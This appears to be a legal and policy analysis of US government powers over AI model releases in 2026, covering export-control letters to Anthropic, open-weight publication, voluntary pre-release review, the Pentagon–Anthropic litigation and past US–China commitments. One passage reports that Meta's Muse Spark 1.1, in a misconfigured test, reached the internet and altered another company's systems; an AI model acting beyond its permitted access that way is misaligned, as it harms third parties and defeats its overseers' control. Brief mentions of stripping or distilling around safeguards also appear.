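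A better argument is that a model's answers, which do leave the server, might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, which could cover a model's explanation of how to build a controlled device. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, and Just Security has made a similar point about models that can produce restricted defence information. This would justify controls on particular answers, but the June letter named whole models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. On the arguments so far, the case against treating access as an export is stronger, though judges often defer to the government on national security.

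The government's position is almost the reverse for open weights. Sending a weight file abroad is the kind of transfer export law was written for, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for these powers. The difficulty for the government is that the law exempts published technology. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed this exemption too. That is hard to accept, because the public could use Fable 5 but not copy it.

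### A letter before an open release

Suppose an American start-up announces that it will publish the weights of its best model in a week, and two days later it receives a letter worded like Anthropic's.

Some of the letter would take effect at once and be hard to dispute, because the weights are still unpublished. The start-up would have to lock out engineers who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and stop sending the weights to foreign cloud companies that planned to offer the model on launch day. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70 per cent. Many of them have citizenship or permanent residence, so the letter would affect a smaller share.

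A developer that applied for a licence would still miss its release date. The regulations give officials up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and that period starts only when BIS registers a properly completed application.

The start-up would probably upload the file to a private page first, since a model the size of Kimi K3 takes more than six hours to upload at one gigabit per second. It would then make the page public by changing a setting. The letter would affect each stage differently:

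| Stage | Published? | Effect of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| File on the start-up's own servers | No | Foreign staff lose access |
| Copy sent to a foreign cloud company before launch | No | Licence needed |
| File on a private Hugging Face page | No | Licence needed if foreign persons can get the file |
| Page opened to everyone | Yes, from that moment | Disputed |
| Users download and share copies | Yes | None |

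The file leaves the rules when the page opens, provided that anyone may download it and pass it on.

The start-up would argue that opening the page needs no licence. The bureau has long let people send work abroad for publication, and its letter can cover only items that are subject to the regulations. The bureau also cannot change the exemption by letter; it would need to issue a public rule. The government would answer that the weights were still unpublished when the start-up opened the page, and that opening it sent foreigners a file named in the letter.

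The start-up seems to have the better reading of the rules. But no court has decided the question, and its managers would risk prison if they were wrong, so most would probably wait. If they did, the letter would stop the release at least temporarily, even if it was unlawful.

The start-up could sue on Thursday, arguing that the letter exceeded the department's powers, for the reasons already given, and that it was a prior restraint on speech. The prior-restraint argument would be stronger than any that Anthropic's customers had, because the start-up wants to publish something. Courts also expect a licence to speak to set a clear standard and to require the government to justify itself to a judge, and the letter would do neither. The argument would be weaker if the judge thought, as the Third Circuit might, that weights are purely functional.

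The start-up would need a ruling by Monday. But if a judge suspended the letter even briefly, the start-up could publish, and that could not be undone. The Fifth Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed in 2016 for much the same reason. A cautious judge would probably leave the letter in force and hear the case quickly, so the start-up would miss its release date even if it won a month later.

A court might never rule on a challenge to the letter, because Commerce could withdraw it and ask for the case to be dismissed as moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit dismissed an appeal over refused arms export licences after the State Department dropped its policy of refusing them. That decision was unpublished and so carries little weight, but government lawyers also argued mootness over the printed-gun files in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department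 of State* (2023). The Supreme Court made this harder in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), which requires a government that changes course during a lawsuit to show that it will not repeat what it did.

The start-up would also find it harder to negotiate than Anthropic did. Anthropic satisfied officials partly by adding a classifier on its own servers, but anyone who downloads open weights can run them without one. The start-up would therefore have to retrain the model to remove the dangerous ability, or keep the weights private.

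All this assumes that the letter arrives before the weights are published. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but Commerce did not write to Anthropic until three days after it, in response to a weakness that outsiders had reported. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter could not have stopped people from using copies they had already downloaded. Announcing a release a week ahead gives officials time to act, so a developer that fears a letter has a good reason to announce and publish on the same day, as Amazon did with Ergo.

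### Chinese models and the warning to other developers

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order drove users to Chinese models they can download. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not consider the timing of either release a coincidence. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

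These facts support a weaker claim. The order could have affected only the timing and advertising of the two releases, because nobody trains a model overnight. The OpenRouter figures cover a period that began about 18 months before the order, and the low prices of Chinese models could explain much of the rise. Showing that the order led customers to switch would require figures from just before and after 12 June.

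The order gave customers a reason to want their own copies of model weights, since Washington cannot switch off a copy on a company's own machines. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Few strong American open-weight models existed in June, so Chinese developers were well placed to benefit. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. That is a fair reading of Washington's motives, but European customers still lost access.

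*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. The House members asked a related question, whether unrestricted open-weight models could do the same things. But Commerce lifted the order only after Anthropic had added safeguards and made promises, so officials may have lifted it because they got what they wanted.

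A developer that publishes a model's weights before a letter arrives cannot then take the model offline, so for open weights, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes too far in concluding that American developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that other companies now know the bureau can restrict how widely their models spread if they stay out of the voluntary review process that the president set up in June.

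## Informal US pressure: voluntary review, federal contracts and the limits on coercion

The voluntary review that Kessler mentioned began with an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a way for developers to show officials their strongest models before release. Officials who want a company to hold back a model can also use contracts, licences, investigations and public criticism, and the company may find it safer to agree than to sue.

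### The June order and the unpublished framework

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. He cancelled the event and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to PBS. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, relayed reports that David Sacks and technology executives had called Trump before he cancelled.

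The version he signed sets out these steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides what result on a classified test of hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is above that line.
3. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other trusted partners.
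4. Officials and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Hacking ability is the only criterion for the review, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The 30-day period also ends with the release to trusted partners, a stage that doesn't exist when a developer posts its weights for everyone at once.

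A developer can legally refuse to take part. The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing models, and it contains no penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers stayed out.

But the order leaves every agency's existing powers intact, and Commerce soon used one of them against Anthropic. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form". MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, went further, calling the framework "voluntary in name only" because companies that do not cooperate might face export controls. That is a fair description for developers of hosted models, given Commerce's action against Anthropic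 in June. The order also gives them no enforceable rights, so they could not sue under it if officials took 60 days instead of 30.

The agencies' detailed framework was due by 1 August. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Secrecy helps officials in any dispute, since a company can't easily show that they have gone beyond unpublished rules.

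### Why open-weight models are reportedly exempt

Open-weight models made by US companies are exempt even from this voluntary process, according to reports Hess summarised on 5 August. MacCarthy thinks the exemption also covers Chinese models. The June order does not distinguish between open and hosted models, so the exemption must come from the framework, and officials could presumably drop it without a new presidential order.

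The administration has not published its reasons. MacCarthy partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. They opposed the export controls that some officials had suggested for Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and defended open models as good for competition. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt open models from testing.

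An outside testing company set up a security test of Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 wrongly, which let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, when it was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy asks why Meta should face weaker testing requirements for the new version just because anyone would be able to download it.

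Officials can test what an open model is able to do with its safeguards removed, as DeepSeek now plans to do before its own releases. The NSA's benchmark is supposed to measure hacking ability, so removable safeguards are no reason to leave open models out. This is a stronger answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can strip them out within minutes. MacCarthy argues that people can get round the safeguards of hosted models too, for example by distilling them, but a hosted provider can detect and block such customers, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

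MacCarthy also thinks a ban on models that fail a test would be worthwhile even though copies would survive, because Washington could still order Hugging Face and the large cloud companies not to host them.

The exemption deprives officials of the advance warning they would need to stop a release. It also gives developers an incentive to publish their weights, which cannot be undone, because doing so lets them avoid a month of government testing. The exemption suggests that in August the administration did not much want to slow American open models, or at least not enough to overrule Nvidia.

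### Releases that companies have restricted

Anthropic's Mythos models show how hard it is to tell a company's own caution from official pressure. In April 2026 Anthropic offered the first Mythos model only to selected organisations for defensive work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand, but the court record of its later dispute with the Pentagon does not suggest that they asked for the restriction.

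The Commerce Department applied pressure in June with a letter that led to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 going offline. Anthropic later promised the government earlier access to some future models, which gives officials more time to ask for a delay.

These are all hosted models, which a company can release gradually and withdraw if something goes wrong. A developer of open weights can also grant early access, but once it publishes the weights, it can no longer offer the government a way to limit or withdraw the release.

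Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, about two months after news of its plans for version 1.2. The gap could be due to extra testing, a private government request or ordinary delay, and no public evidence favours one explanation over the others.

### Contracts, chips, electricity and investigations

Washington has more to threaten some open-weight developers with than others. The ratings below are estimates based on what each company sells and needs.

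| Means of pressure | Nvidia | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Chip export rules | Very strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Electricity and building permits | Indirect | Moderate | Moderate |
| Investigations and lawsuits | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Public criticism by the president | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Amazon's cloud division stores data for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and it shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies. By contrast, Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and Nvidia sells most of its chips to other companies.

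Nvidia needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell its best chips in China, and the department can change the terms at short notice. Rules such as the department's November one on remote access, which the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, also matter to Amazon, which rents out computing power around the world. An official could leave a licence application undecided, and the applicant would have trouble proving why.

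Electricity is a possible source of leverage over Amazon and Meta, which are building data centres that need enormous amounts of power. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected an agreement that would have let a Pennsylvania nuclear plant supply more electricity directly to an Amazon data centre. The decision shows how much a regulator can hold up, though it had nothing to do with AI releases. The White House has less control over electricity than over exports, because the commission is formally independent and states and utilities make many of the decisions. The White House could more easily withhold favours, such as quick permits to build on federal land.

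The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 and Amazon in 2023 under competition law. Meta won its case in November 2025, after five years of legal costs and uncertainty about whether it would have to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. After that experience, Meta would take even a vague threat of a new investigation seriously.

Public criticism from the White House can work within hours. In April 2025, after a report that Amazon would show shoppers how much tariffs added to its prices, the White House press secretary called the plan a "hostile and political act" and Trump phoned Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Amazon said the same day that it had considered the idea only for one part of its site and would not go ahead. But Amazon lost almost nothing by dropping the idea, and it would presumably resist harder over a model it had spent heavily to train.

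Start-ups such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines have fewer government contracts to lose. Officials might put pressure on them through their backers, including Nvidia, which has invested in both. But Washington needs Nvidia's chips for its own AI policy, and would seriously harm that policy if it damaged the company to stop the release of one free model.

### What the Pentagon did to Anthropic

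The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far officials will go when a company refuses them, although the dispute was about how the military could use a hosted model, not about releasing weights. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic had a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and its terms forbade the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

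On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. The threats were at odds, since they treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

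The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access that day. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue.

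The formal paperwork for the designation followed on 3 March and rested mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, though Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object. The next day, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

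### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
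| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly every claim | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already suspended the measures on 26 March. In her final ruling in August, she found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also found no legal authority for Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish a critic.

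The majority in Washington, by contrast, reasoned that Anthropic could limit what later versions of Claude would do for the military, because it shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not use the old version forever. That was enough to meet the 2018 act's definition, which depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive, hostile acts and not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and warns that any technology supplier with unwelcome contract terms is now at risk. CCIA is a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson made much the same point about any company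 that replaced Anthropic.

In practice, the restrictions are narrower than those Trump and Hegseth announced in February. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Contractors may still use Claude for their other business.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reported in mid-November that the appeals ruling stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed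 similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The appeals ruling would apply less clearly to an open-weight developer. The Pentagon can keep a copy of published weights and run it indefinitely, so the developer has less power to deny it anything. Publishing weights is also hard to describe as manipulating a military system. But the majority's argument about future versions would still apply if the Pentagon depended on the developer for updates.

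Officials could more easily use an ordinary contract. The Pentagon could require a supplier to keep private any model it builds for the military, and few judges would object. Its legal position would be weaker if it required Amazon never to publish any strong model as a condition of keeping the Pentagon's cloud business. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the programme it is paying for. To rely on that ruling, Amazon would first have to persuade a court that publishing weights is speech.

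### When a request becomes a threat

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private party to do something the law does not require. Officials may argue, criticise and ask, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech. The Supreme Court has defined this limit mainly in three cases.

Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it mentioned in its notices that it could recommend prosecution and that the police had the lists. Officers then visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats". It treated the scheme as a prior restraint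 without any of the safeguards that a lawful one needs.

NRA v. Vullo (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator. According to the National Rifle Association, she told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. They considered the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. Real violations by Lloyd's did not excuse her. Lin relied on Vullo in August for the point that officials can attack speech by attacking a company's business relationships.

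Two states and five social media users had far less success in Murthy v. Missouri (2024), where they complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the pressure amounted to unlawful coercion. The plaintiffs could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts or was likely to do so again.

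### A call about a new model

Suppose that Nvidia is a week from publishing the weights of a new Nemotron model, and a senior Commerce official telephones its chief executive. The law would depend on what the official says:

| What the official does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Asks for 30 days to test the model and explains the danger | Lawful persuasion |
| Adds that the department will publicly call the release reckless | Probably lawful, since officials may criticise |
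| Mentions, without further comment, that Nvidia has chip licences pending | Disputed |
| Says that Nvidia will lose the licences if it publishes | Unlawful coercion, if publishing weights is protected speech |

The third version would produce the hardest case. A remark about the licences sounds like a warning when it comes from the official who signs them, though a junior scientist at a testing agency could make it innocently. Under Vullo, a judge would consider the official's power over the licences along with the words. Commerce might reply that it was only describing its workload. Nvidia's best evidence would be a licence that officials had been about to approve but held up after the company published its model weights.

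Even an open threat might be lawful if a court decided that weights are purely functional rather than speech, because Vullo protects a company from pressure on its business only when officials are trying to suppress speech. Nvidia could argue instead that Commerce had used its export powers for a purpose that Congress never intended, but that claim would be harder to win because the 2018 export act rules out most ordinary court review.

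Officials might prefer to ask Hugging Face not to host the model. This would resemble the Rhode Island case more closely, because a platform that carries many models has little reason to risk its business for one of them. Nvidia would be in the publishers' position and could sue, but under Murthy it would have to show that the platform acted because of the government and not under its own safety rules.

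If Nvidia agreed to the request, probably nobody else could challenge it. A university researcher who had wanted the weights would have to prove that Nvidia would otherwise have published them. Nvidia could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had its own doubts about safety.

### Why a company might give in anyway

Even a company with the better legal case would often lose less by agreeing to a 30-day test than by suing. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, which is fast for a federal court. But her final ruling took 181 days, and Anthropic lost the case in Washington after 200. The leading open model can change within weeks, so a developer that wins the right to publish after six months may find that few people still want its model.

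Companies may also have more to lose by resisting government pressure than by withholding a model. Nvidia gives its models away partly because people need chips to run them, so it would be irrational to endanger its chip licences over one model. Amazon would likewise hesitate to risk its government cloud business over Ergo. Their managers have a duty to shareholders and may reasonably decide to let others defend a constitutional principle.

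Unlawful pressure is also hard to prove. Anthropic won in California largely because Trump and Hegseth had attacked its attitude and politics in public, and most officials are more careful. If a licence took four months instead of two and nobody explained why, Nvidia's lawyers would have little evidence to show a judge. A plaintiff who wins may still get no compensation. In 2025, after the Supreme Court's ruling in Vullo, an appeals court still ended the damages claim against the regulator, holding that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

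Anthropic's refusal is evidence that a developer can resist informal pressure. It kept its two restrictions, and the government noted in court that the company's valuation had risen. Lin answered that her injunction had protected Anthropic for most of that time, so the example may encourage only companies that expect similar protection from a judge. Anthropic also had many customers outside government, and its founding commitment to AI safety meant that giving in would have hurt its standing with its staff and the public. A developer whose identity depends on open release might resist for similar reasons.

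Companies would probably accept a delay more readily than a permanent ban. Nvidia could wait a month without changing its strategy, but promising never to publish strong models would mean abandoning that strategy and losing users to Moonshot or DeepSeek. Informal pressure is therefore most useful for giving officials time to test a model and to use some legal power if the results are bad. It is least useful against a small team that has no federal contracts or pending licence applications and does not intend to tell anyone before it uploads the weights.

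## Past promises: cyber theft, fentanyl, the Iran deal and Medellín v. Texas

If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep dangerous weights private, each would have to trust the other to restrain its own developers for years. Both governments have made similar promises before. China promised in 2015 not to hack foreign companies for commercial gain, and in 2018 to ban fentanyl-type drugs as a class. In 2008 President George W. Bush failed to make Texas obey an international court, and in 2018 the United States left a nuclear agreement with Iran.

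### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama announced that he and Xi Jinping had reached a "common understanding" about hacking, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. Each also agreed to answer the other's requests for help with investigations. Officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well they had answered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

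The promise was narrower than it sounded. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted that both leaders tacitly accepted that their countries would go on hacking for national security. The word "knowingly" also meant that Beijing did not break its promise if Chinese criminals stole from an American company without Beijing's knowledge.

Nine months later the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers hacking before and after the summit by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye found that these groups had broken into organisations' networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 times in the United States. The monthly number of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).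 Security executives and government advisers told Reuters, in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), that China seemed to be keeping its word.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so something else must have started it. There are several candidates:

- **American pressure.** In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first such case against a foreign government's personnel. By August 2015 officials were reportedly preparing sanctions too.
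- **Xi's reforms.** Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. His main reorganisation of the armed forces came in December 2015, too late to explain the start of the decline.
- **Exposure.** In 2013 security researchers publicly traced years of thefts to a Chinese army unit. At least one group replaced its tools after a later report described them.
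- **Better concealment or new targets.** FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, largely on its customers' networks. A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky told Reuters of a flurry of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea.

The timing best fits American pressure as the cause, since the decline followed the charges within weeks. Xi may also have wanted tighter control of his hackers anyway, in which case he gave up little by making the promise. FireEye treated the agreement as one point in a longer change, and suspected that a further dip just before the summit was meant to spare Xi embarrassment.

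After the summit, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. The understanding allowed theft for the Chinese armed forces but not for Chinese manufacturers. Either could have used the files, and FireEye could not see who received them.

By 2018 US officials had concluded that China was breaking its 2015 commitment. In March the US Trade Representative found that the Chinese government was still breaking into American companies' networks to steal commercial secrets, though the office needed such a finding to justify tariffs. In November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the commitment allowed. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies and organisations, in association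 with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The secretaries of state and homeland security said this violated the commitment. Beijing denied the accusations. The two men were never arrested, so no court has tested the charges.

If the charges are true, Beijing was mostly unwilling to keep its promise, because a government can order its own security ministry to stop. In other cases, it is more plausible that Beijing was unable to keep it. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three people linked to Boyusec, a security firm in Guangzhou, with stealing from companies including Siemens, but did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement. FireEye doubted that the state directed all 72 groups to the same degree, since Chinese hackers include contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers.

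Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether its leaders approved the work in Tianjin, or whether there would have been more hacking without the promise. A broken promise about weights would usually be easier to spot, because developers release them publicly. Keeping that promise would also be harder for Beijing, which would have to stop private companies from acting on their own behalf.

### Fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it

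Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller. Illegal versions have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. In 2016 and 2017, 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from shipments came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

China used to ban fentanyl variants one at a time, and by early 2019 it controlled more than two dozen (Medical Dialogues, *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs as controlled substance*, 2019). The bans had some effect, since American seizures of a variant fell after China banned it. But a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell a new version that was still legal in China.

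Xi promised Trump in December 2018 that China would control the whole class of fentanyl-related substances, and it did so from 1 May 2019. UNODC's *Announcement to place all fentanyl-related substances under national control* (2019) explains that the rule defines the class by chemical structure. It covers substances made by changing specified parts of the fentanyl molecule, for example by swapping one ring of atoms for another. Sellers could no longer escape the law by inventing a variant, and prosecutors no longer had to wait for the government to list each one. The Los Angeles Times' *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (2019) described this as a change US officials had long wanted.

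In March 2025 the State Department reported that US authorities had detected "almost no" fentanyl or close variants coming straight from China since the change. Beijing had kept a promise about private sellers, and the drop lasted through several years of bad relations with Washington.

China did what it promised, but the trade survived because Chinese suppliers switched to precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and Mexican criminal groups made the drug. US deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to 77,695 in the year to June 2023.

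Precursors are harder to control than fentanyl because many have legitimate uses. Liu (2026) told Congress in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* that the industry that produces them also supplies makers of medicines, plastics and electronics. When China controls one chemical, traffickers can look for an uncontrolled substitute.

China's help with precursors has followed its wider relationship with the United States fairly closely:

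| Date | Relations with Washington | China's action on drugs |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Suspends counter-narcotics cooperation |
| November 2023 to September 2024 | Xi and Biden meet in San Francisco | Resumes talks and controls seven more chemicals, including three fentanyl precursors |
| February to July 2025 | Trump imposes a tariff over fentanyl | Protests, but controls two more precursors |
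| October to November 2025 | Xi and Trump meet in South Korea | Requires permits to export 13 chemicals to North America |
| May 2026 | Xi and Trump meet in Beijing | Adds three chemicals |
| September 2026 | Xi and Trump meet in Washington | Adds two more, making 18 |

The 2025 tariff is the main exception, since China tightened its rules during a trade dispute. But those two controls also completed China's obligations under a UN drug convention, so they may not have been a concession to Trump. The tariff was also not the only reason for the later controls. The US Supreme Court struck it down in February 2026, according to Associated Press' *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026), and China expanded its list twice afterwards. Beijing still had other things to gain, including an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, reported in Xinhua's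 *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that Beijing cannot fully police the trade. A US commission concluded in 2022 that China's chemical and drug industries had "outpaced the government's efforts to regulate them", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2024). Officials have to watch a huge number of companies, and some brokers look like any other exporter.

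The evidence that Beijing was unwilling to act is at least as strong. It suspended cooperation in 2022 over Taiwan, which had nothing to do with its ability to inspect chemical companies. The State Department complained in 2025 that China had often failed to act against companies selling precursors that were not on its control lists. The lack of a legal basis may partly excuse this, but the police have found ways round that problem when they wanted to. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they arrested 21 people in Hebei and elsewhere and seized unlisted chemicals, after the FBI had passed on information in May. That case involved synthetic cannabis, not fentanyl. A much slower case began with a tip from US drug agents in 2023 and led to two convictions in China only in August 2026.

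Liu accepts that Beijing can add chemicals to its lists quickly, but regards the lists as only a first test. Refused export permits, seizures, prosecutions and company closures would be better evidence of enforcement, but China publishes little about them. The US Drug Enforcement Administration also closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024, which probably made Chinese enforcement harder to observe.

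Researchers also disagree about how much Chinese controls have reduced American deaths, which fell to about 37,400 in 2025. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, used government data and Reddit discussions to argue that a supply disruption explains part of the fall. They think Chinese action on precursors may have contributed. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that they give these controls too much weight and underrate traffickers' ability to adapt.

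The timing also makes it harder to credit China with the fall in deaths. The fall began in mid-2023, while China's cooperation was still suspended and more than a year before the controls of September 2024. Chinese controls could have started it only if officials had acted earlier without announcing it. Later controls may still have helped sustain the decline, since the US drug agency thinks some Mexican producers are now struggling to get certain precursors.

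A release threshold for AI models could have the same weakness as the 2019 drug rule if it covered only finished models. A developer barred from publishing its strongest model might publish a weaker one with the training data and instructions for improving it, leaving someone abroad to make the improvements. Beijing would at least have far fewer companies to watch than it has in the chemical trade.

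### How the United States left the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China and four other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions (Kerr and Katzman 2018, *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*). Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal. *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (Katzman, Kerr and Heitshusen 2018) reports that the other five powers had consistently said the deal was achieving its main aims. Trump objected to the terms themselves, such as the expiry dates on some of Iran's limits.

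Leaving the Iran deal was legally easy because nobody had signed it and it described its terms as "voluntary measures". The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) explains that both the Obama and Trump administrations considered it a political commitment, a promise without legal force. A treaty would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president who makes a political commitment alone can also end it alone, according to the service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*.

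American sanctions law made leaving the deal even easier. Congress had kept its sanctions on Iran but let the president waive them for limited periods. Obama had in effect promised that the government would keep renewing the waivers. One important waiver was due to expire on 12 May 2018, and Trump declined to renew it. Foreign companies then had 90 to 180 days to wind up their business in Iran or risk American penalties.

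Some European officials argued that the Iran deal had become binding when the UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. The resolution "calls upon" countries to support the deal, and lawyers disagree about whether that phrase creates a duty. Trump restored the sanctions anyway.

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) blames Obama for much of this, because he chose a form with no legal force instead of submitting the deal to the Senate as a treaty. That choice explains why leaving was so simple, but Obama had little chance of getting a treaty. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, and a treaty would have needed 67 votes in favour.

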